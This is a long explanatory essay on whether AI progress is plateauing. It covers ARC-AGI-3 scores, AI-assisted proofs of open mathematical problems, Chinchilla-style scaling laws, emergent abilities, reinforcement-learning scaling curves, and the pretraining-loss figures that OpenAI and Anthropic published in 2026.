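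Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the standard for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. The score for a level is (human moves ÷ AI moves)², capped at 100%. If the person takes 20 moves, a model that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A very low score can therefore come from solving levels in too many moves as well as from failing to solve them.

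The early failures were much like those the critics would have predicted. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly treated new games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves playing by the wrong rules. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning.

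Much of the argument over these scores concerns the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A second setup also saves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the second. It still scored 96.7% in the second setup with its reasoning setting switched off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

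The higher score seems a fair measure of what the whole system can do, although the gap might suggest that the software was solving the games. Software helps unfairly only if it contains knowledge of the test. Using software hand-built for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Saving a model's reasoning doesn't give it any knowledge of the test, and people also remember what they were thinking on the previous move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all of a developer's customers and that nobody designed for the test.

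Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because the format has been public since March 2026 and developers can train on games like these without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored lower than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

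Fairly narrow systems can also do well on the older puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition with a system that runs offline, scoring 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A model trained from scratch with 76 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. High ARC scores are good evidence that a system can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar kinds. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

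### Problems with no answer to copy

A model can't copy an answer that nobody has found, so unsolved problems make a stronger test. One of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations, had been open for roughly 90 years. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0.

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (internal friction) and **f** is any outside force, with density set to 1. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·**u** = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

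In September 2026, an OpenAI system showed that systems trained on patterns can solve problems unlike those they were trained on. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. Writing down a flow that reaches infinite speed and using the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate the force needed to produce it is easy, but that force normally becomes infinite too, which makes the result uninteresting. The system found a flow in which the other terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

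People had already done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each well-behaved. By 2023 they had made it work for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only with a badly behaved force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the remaining problem was to produce a singularity with a smooth force. OpenAI's system relied heavily on the pair's work and had access to a stored copy of the internet.

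OpenAI's staff chose the problems and ran the search. They told some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. They also set easier problems. About 100 agents solved one, a version for the Euler equations with no outside force, in around 50 hours. The staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They switched to a better version of the model partway through.

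The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, which Willison used to estimate the cost of the whole project, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

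Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI denies having seen that work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. But the pair had solved a version of the Euler problem and had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so the agents had no complete solution to copy.

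Alpöge and Claude went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extend to values of *s* where that sum has no finite total. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of ½, which would tell us how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August 2026, though Anthropic reports that the attempt led to a different new result about the zeta function.

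The proof followed on 20 November. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the search towards a promising approach, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. One of its suggestions concerned a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude worked out how long the chain should be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged his limited command of some of the mathematics and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, independent specialists confirmed that it was correct and that it proved the right statement.

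Nobody fully understands the proof yet, so it is hard to say how original its ideas are. OpenAI had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the earlier proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with, but the new one looked "completely different" at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shown it to colleagues, but it became public only after Alpöge's announcement, so Claude is unlikely to have drawn on it.

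OpenAI also published 706 significant mathematical results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### What the results do to the pattern-fitting argument

These systems can do more than recombine stored answers. No stored answer existed for the Navier–Stokes problem, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains arguments that its human co-discoverer can't fully follow. A critic could still say that the models recombine known ideas and rules of logic, but human mathematicians do that too, so it gives no reason to expect AI to achieve less than they do.

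The Navier–Stokes agents could not simply try everything. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each step would have 10^100 possible routes, and the agents wrote only about 10^11 tokens. They needed a good sense of which steps were worth trying, and that sense came largely from training. The major results began when OpenAI moved to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76, after more than a year of giving its models open mathematical problems. Training after pretraining probably contributed as well.

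It is less clear that the models learn as efficiently as people. In a new ARC game they now need about as few moves as good human players, but that comparison leaves out everything the models learned beforehand. A typical 13-year-old has heard or read fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is more than 2,000 times as many words. Evolution gives a child a head start that a new network lacks, so comparing their word counts isn't entirely fair. Still, a system that needs so many examples may struggle in a field where few exist.

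The successes also come from areas where answers can be checked. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong. Mathematics fits that description unusually well, because agents can test each other's arguments and discard the bad ones, and Lean can check the final proof. Mathematics also requires no evidence about causes, so these results don't answer Pearl's argument about what can be learned from observation alone.

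Even if Mukunda is right, the models can do some work without an automatic checker. The Navier–Stokes agents found their proof before GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean, so they must have been able to recognise a sound argument in ordinary mathematical language. But a proof is either valid or not. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, where the couple may disagree about what makes a good one.

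## What do scaling laws say about diminishing returns?

Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's loss will fall if they train it with more computing power. They do this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. People who expect a plateau and people who expect progress to continue both cite these formulas.

### How researchers fitted the laws

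*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law for models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. This means that multiplying an input by a fixed amount always multiplies the loss by a fixed fraction. Doubling the number of weights, with plenty of data, multiplied the loss by 0.95. With training compute *C* split optimally between model size and data, loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.05), so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

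These are poor returns, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. He thinks the study's well-known graphs disguise this because their axes are logarithmic. Equal distances along the horizontal axis represent equal multiples of compute, so a very large increase in cost looks small.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported results from more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. It traced part of the disagreement to the size of the steps in gradient descent. Developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every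 run to the same length, so a model measured partway through had a higher loss than if its steps had been shrunk on time for a shorter run. This distorted their estimate of how much extra text helped.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and used the same compute to train on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

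Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text per weight, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss *L* of a model with *N* weights and *D* training tokens as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

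Their published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *a* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. *E* is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of 1.85, because only the size term, 0.083, would disappear.

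Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, because each token requires a multiplication and an addition for every weight to make the prediction, and roughly twice that much work to calculate the slopes. Ten times the weights and ten times the tokens therefore need a hundred times the compute. The size term falls to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, for a loss of 1.81. The removable part of the loss, everything above *E*, halves from 0.247 to 0.124.

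The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots on a graph, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had also stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues' new estimates are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658.

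| Weights and tokens, compared with Chinchilla | Training compute (operations) | Loss with the published constants | Loss with the new constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times both | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 100 times both | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 times both | 5.9 × 10^29 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The irreducible error is itself an extrapolation, and two fits to much the same experiments disagree about it. With ten times both inputs, the published constants predict a loss slightly below the lowest value that the new constants allow. The irreducible error also applies only to one collection of text, split into tokens in one way. OpenAI's recent loss of about 0.76 doesn't contradict an irreducible error of 1.69, because OpenAI measures that loss on its own computer code, and code is usually easier to predict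 than prose.

### Why both sides can cite the same curve

Returns diminish from the start. With the published constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, the next by 0.06 and the one after that by 0.03. But progress never suddenly stops on this curve. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the removable part of the loss, and the loss looks flat only when little of that part is left. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, therefore suggests using "diminishing returns" to mean results worse than the known power law predicts.

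A small fall in loss can also come with a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem is easy to predict except for one step that requires an insight. If the probability a model gives that step rises from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0045, but the model goes from nearly always missing the step to usually finding it. Chinchilla's seven-point gain on MMLU came with a predicted fall in loss of less than 0.06. Conversely, loss can fall without a useful gain in ability, as when a model gets better at predicting the layout of web pages.

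Developers have no theory for predicting which abilities will appear at a given loss. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

Researchers' attempts to fill this gap with data have had mixed results. Krajewski and colleagues' formula works for several benchmarks, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also cites evidence that loss tracks ability across models of different sizes and designs if the pretraining data stay the same. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) accepts that the link is surprisingly strong but finds many exceptions. A fall in loss is therefore a safer guide to ability within one family of models than across families.

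### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, larger models could gain unexpected abilities even while loss falls smoothly, and a list of things today's models can't do would be weak evidence of a plateau.

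Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.7^10). At 80% per token the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. As the model's accuracy per token improves steadily, its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

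Scoring methods don't explain every apparent jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer on two sets of multiple-choice exams, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results on longer sums fell into distinct clusters instead of spreading evenly, even on a continuous measure of error. If larger models are more likely to land in the successful cluster, the average over many runs can rise gradually while any single run appears to jump.

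The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers also see sharp changes inside networks during a single training run. For example, the network that first memorised remainders learned to calculate them late in training.

A jump in performance that comes from how a task is scored can still be real for people who buy AI systems. A ten-step calculation with one wrong step may be worthless, so steady improvement in each step could make a model useful quite abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests that forecasters might see this coming if they measure the individual steps, but it doesn't show that usefulness will change gradually.

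### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. To study the next stage, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured a model's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a set of maths problems that succeed. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*k*)

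*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *R*max is the ceiling, *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *k* sets the steepness. Suppose *k* is 1 and a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point of 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours. It would reach 56% after 10,000 GPU-hours and just under 60% after 100,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points, and the second adds only about three.

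Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. So reinforcement learning can plateau, but the ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings.

It is hard to tell early in training whether a model's performance will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a formula with no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the early part of two training runs almost perfectly. When the researchers extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model training on maths alone stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while the one training on maths and programming levelled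 off.

Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. As the total budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for one small model. Chess is much simpler than language, but a language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern. If the result holds for the largest models, a fall in pretraining loss improves them more than the loss curve alone suggests.

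### The cost of longer reasoning

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts for its o1 model to compare reinforcement learning with longer chains of thought on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Lengthening the chains of thought to use 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The score rose only from about 33% to 66% when reinforcement learning used 100 times as much compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord found a similar slope in OpenAI's chart for o3.

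Early gains from reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training because developers had spent so little on it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He also argued that most of its benefit comes from making longer reasoning worthwhile. Companies have to pay for that reasoning every time somebody asks a question, rather than once, as with training.

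*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, objects that he read his slopes from a few points on charts with little detail. Better training methods could make the slope steeper, and in Khatri and colleagues' experiments some methods improved more than twice as fast as others. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on them.

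In another reply beneath *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the online version of Ord's paper, one reader argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping, so it makes possible some tasks that an older model could not do however long it reasoned. Ord agreed that it makes longer reasoning more productive, but stressed that users still have to pay for the reasoning. Another reader guessed that the millionfold figure should be between 1,000 and 10,000. Ord also conceded that he had overstated his conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

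Whether the costs matter depends on what the answers are worth. Ord doubts that someone who pays about $1 a day for a chatbot would pay $1,000 for a much better one. But *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* points out that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved a research problem that a $100 query could not. The Navier–Stokes proof, which used about $6.5 million of output tokens at public prices, suggests that such problems exist. If costs really fell by a factor of five to ten each year, the same work would cost $65,000 to $260,000 two years later. Few everyday tasks would justify even that, so expensive reasoning could transform research well before it affected most office work.

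Ord's argument allows for progress from sources other than longer reasoning. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he expected developers to return to pretraining and combine all three approaches. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 fits that expectation.

### What a fitted law can forecast

Scaling laws are most reliable for predicting how far the loss will fall when the same kind of model is trained on the same kind of data with somewhat more compute. The Chinchilla formula fits the experiments behind it well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the models used to fit it and the models it had to predict. Its advice about balancing model size and data seems more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found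 that this advice still held after deliberate changes to the figures used in the fit.

The formula predicts the loss for a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, but not whether anyone can find that much text or afford the chips. It also doesn't account for future improvements in method. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, but a law that assumed Gopher's balance of model size and text would not have predicted Chinchilla's improvement.

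A loss well above the curve would be a warning of a technical plateau, though a programming error or poor data could also cause this. A loss on the curve would not show how near the floor is, because the two sets of constants in the table predict similar losses. Before rounding, the predictions differ by only about 0.04 for a model like Chinchilla, and by about 0.07 with a hundred times the compute. Training that larger model is unlikely to show which set is right, because developers have since changed their data and methods, and each change can alter the constants.

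## Has progress levelled off so far?

Critics and journalists have said several times since 2022 that deep learning had stalled or soon would, and each time AI systems went on to become much more capable. But the reports from late 2024 were partly right, because figures OpenAI published two years later show that its pretraining had barely improved since GPT-4.

### The wall of March 2022

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. He argued that scaling laws were only generalisations from a few years of experience and could fail. Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, had already slowed. He also objected that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding them. Models larger than GPT-3 had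 improved less at truthfulness and common sense than at other things, and Marcus suggested that developers might already be near diminishing returns.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. Epoch AI scores a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 113 and the first GPT-4 at 126 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 was still a neural network trained to predict text, without the symbolic component that Marcus had recommended.

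Scaling was therefore not close to exhausted in 2022. Marcus's complaint about truthfulness has held up better, since chatbots still make things up. But systems can keep a fault for years while improving quickly at almost everything else.

### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus wrote that events had proved him right.

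Sutskever went further at the NeurIPS conference that December. He said pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power kept growing but there was only one internet to train on. He still expected AI to keep improving and eventually become superintelligent, and he named agents, artificially generated data and longer reasoning as possible ways forward. Headlines about a wall in AI applied a claim about one stage of training to the whole field.

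The public record partly supported the headlines. GPT-4 had what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run at the top of the ECI. In May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's GPT-4o held the top score with 128.8. That was less than three points above GPT-4, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

But the slowdown had ended before the headlines appeared. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the full version scored 142.7 that December. The best score had risen by about 14 points in seven months, after rising by less than three points in the previous fourteen months. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so it did not contradict what Sutskever had said about pretraining.

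### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, eight points above the latest GPT-4o and higher than any earlier model without reasoning training. This was clear progress over GPT-4o, but o1 had scored five points higher than GPT-4.5 two months before, so customers could already use a better model.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about what a model with that name would do. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* began as a list of ideas about the path to AGI, drafted before the launch, and its author found nothing to change afterwards. He did add a complaint about how GPT-5 automatically determined whether a question needed careful reasoning. Users reported that it often got this wrong, and a person who got a quick, poor answer might not have known that the same product could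 give a much better one. In a New Yorker essay that month, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

The size of the advance depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. It scored 150 on the ECI, only three points above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. But it scored 24 points above GPT-4, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had already released most of that improvement in intermediate models, so there was little left to surprise people when GPT-5 launched.

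By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. The best public models had gained another 12.5 points, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, within a year of Newport's question, though the question was a reasonable one.

### What the companies' loss curves show

Outsiders could only guess how pretraining was going until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists those losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index (AECI). The more detailed values come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay.

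| OpenAI model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next token is e^(−loss). This probability rose from 37.2% for GPT-3.5 to 40.3% for GPT-4. Two years later it was only 40.6% for o3, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached 46.7%.

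So pretraining at OpenAI did stall, at least in the models it released. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which fits The Information's account of Orion. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning made the models much more capable, as the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show.

Loss can also stay flat while a company's methods improve, if the company uses the improvements to lower its prices. OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 Turbo, the model before it, so it had probably found a cheaper way to reach about the same loss.

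The stall ended in 2026. thezvi dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, released that February, and notes that GPT-5.5, released in April, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall to 0.761 came in the seven months after April. OpenAI attributes the faster progress mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

Anthropic's losses follow a similar course:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
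|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
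| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, but the last scored more than ten points higher than the first. As at OpenAI, reinforcement learning improved capabilities at Anthropic while pretraining loss stayed flat, although for a shorter period.

The loss for Anthropic's models was still falling, but the recent speed-up in that fall is less clear than it looks on a chart. The loss fell by about 0.002 a month between February 2025 and April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview with a loss of 0.250. It then fell by nearly 0.004 a month until November, the date of an unreleased model. But that model appears on the chart months earlier than it would if it were dated by its launch, which makes the fall look faster. Among announced models alone, the loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 in the autumn, which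 is close to the earlier pace.

### How far can the curves be trusted?

OpenAI accepts that its held-out code is a small sample, according to thezvi. The small size matters less for comparing models, because unusually difficult code would raise every model's loss and change the differences between models much less. A bigger concern is that code from one company may not represent text in general. Pachocki warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to what they could do, because of the text they learned from.

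OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. GPT-4o may therefore have improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows. Suppose a piece of code contains 100 tokens under the old tokenizer and the model's losses on them add up to 91, an average of 0.91. If the new tokenizer uses longer tokens and splits the same code into 95, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a higher average loss, 0.96, because the same total is divided by a smaller number. The tokenizer change can't explain the steep fall of 2026, since it came two years earlier.

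One way to avoid the problem is to divide the total by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. In the example, if the code is 400 bytes long, both models need 0.33 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to report their results this way.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. An artefact could arise if, for example, newer models had trained on more code resembling the test sample, and so predicted it better without becoming much more able in general.

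Two pieces of evidence make that explanation less likely. Anthropic's losses also flattened and then fell, although it used different data. Microsoft also tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission. Its loss was 0.819, much lower than GPT-4.5's and close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. So a second developer achieved a loss that OpenAI had not reached in any model released before 2026. But this is not a fully independent check, because Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI and had access to the test data through a special arrangement.

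MAI-2 Base and OpenAI's models are the only ones from different companies whose losses we can compare directly, because they use the same tokenizer. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 therefore isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.732.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, some Google DeepMind researchers raise a more basic objection, which is that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that has learned a popular misconception will be good at predicting text that repeats it. The loss curves are strong evidence that pretraining is still improving, but whether the models are becoming more useful has to be tested separately.

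### What the capability indexes show

An index is useful because no single test suits both GPT-3.5 and GPT-6. The ECI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare candidates who sat different papers, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a simple version, a model of capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* of

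1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

where *k* sets how sharply the score rises as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests and so reveal which was harder.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two scores fix the scale for every other model. The gap between 140 and 150 is the same size as the gap between 150 and 160, but a model that scores 160 isn't 14% more capable than one that scores 140.

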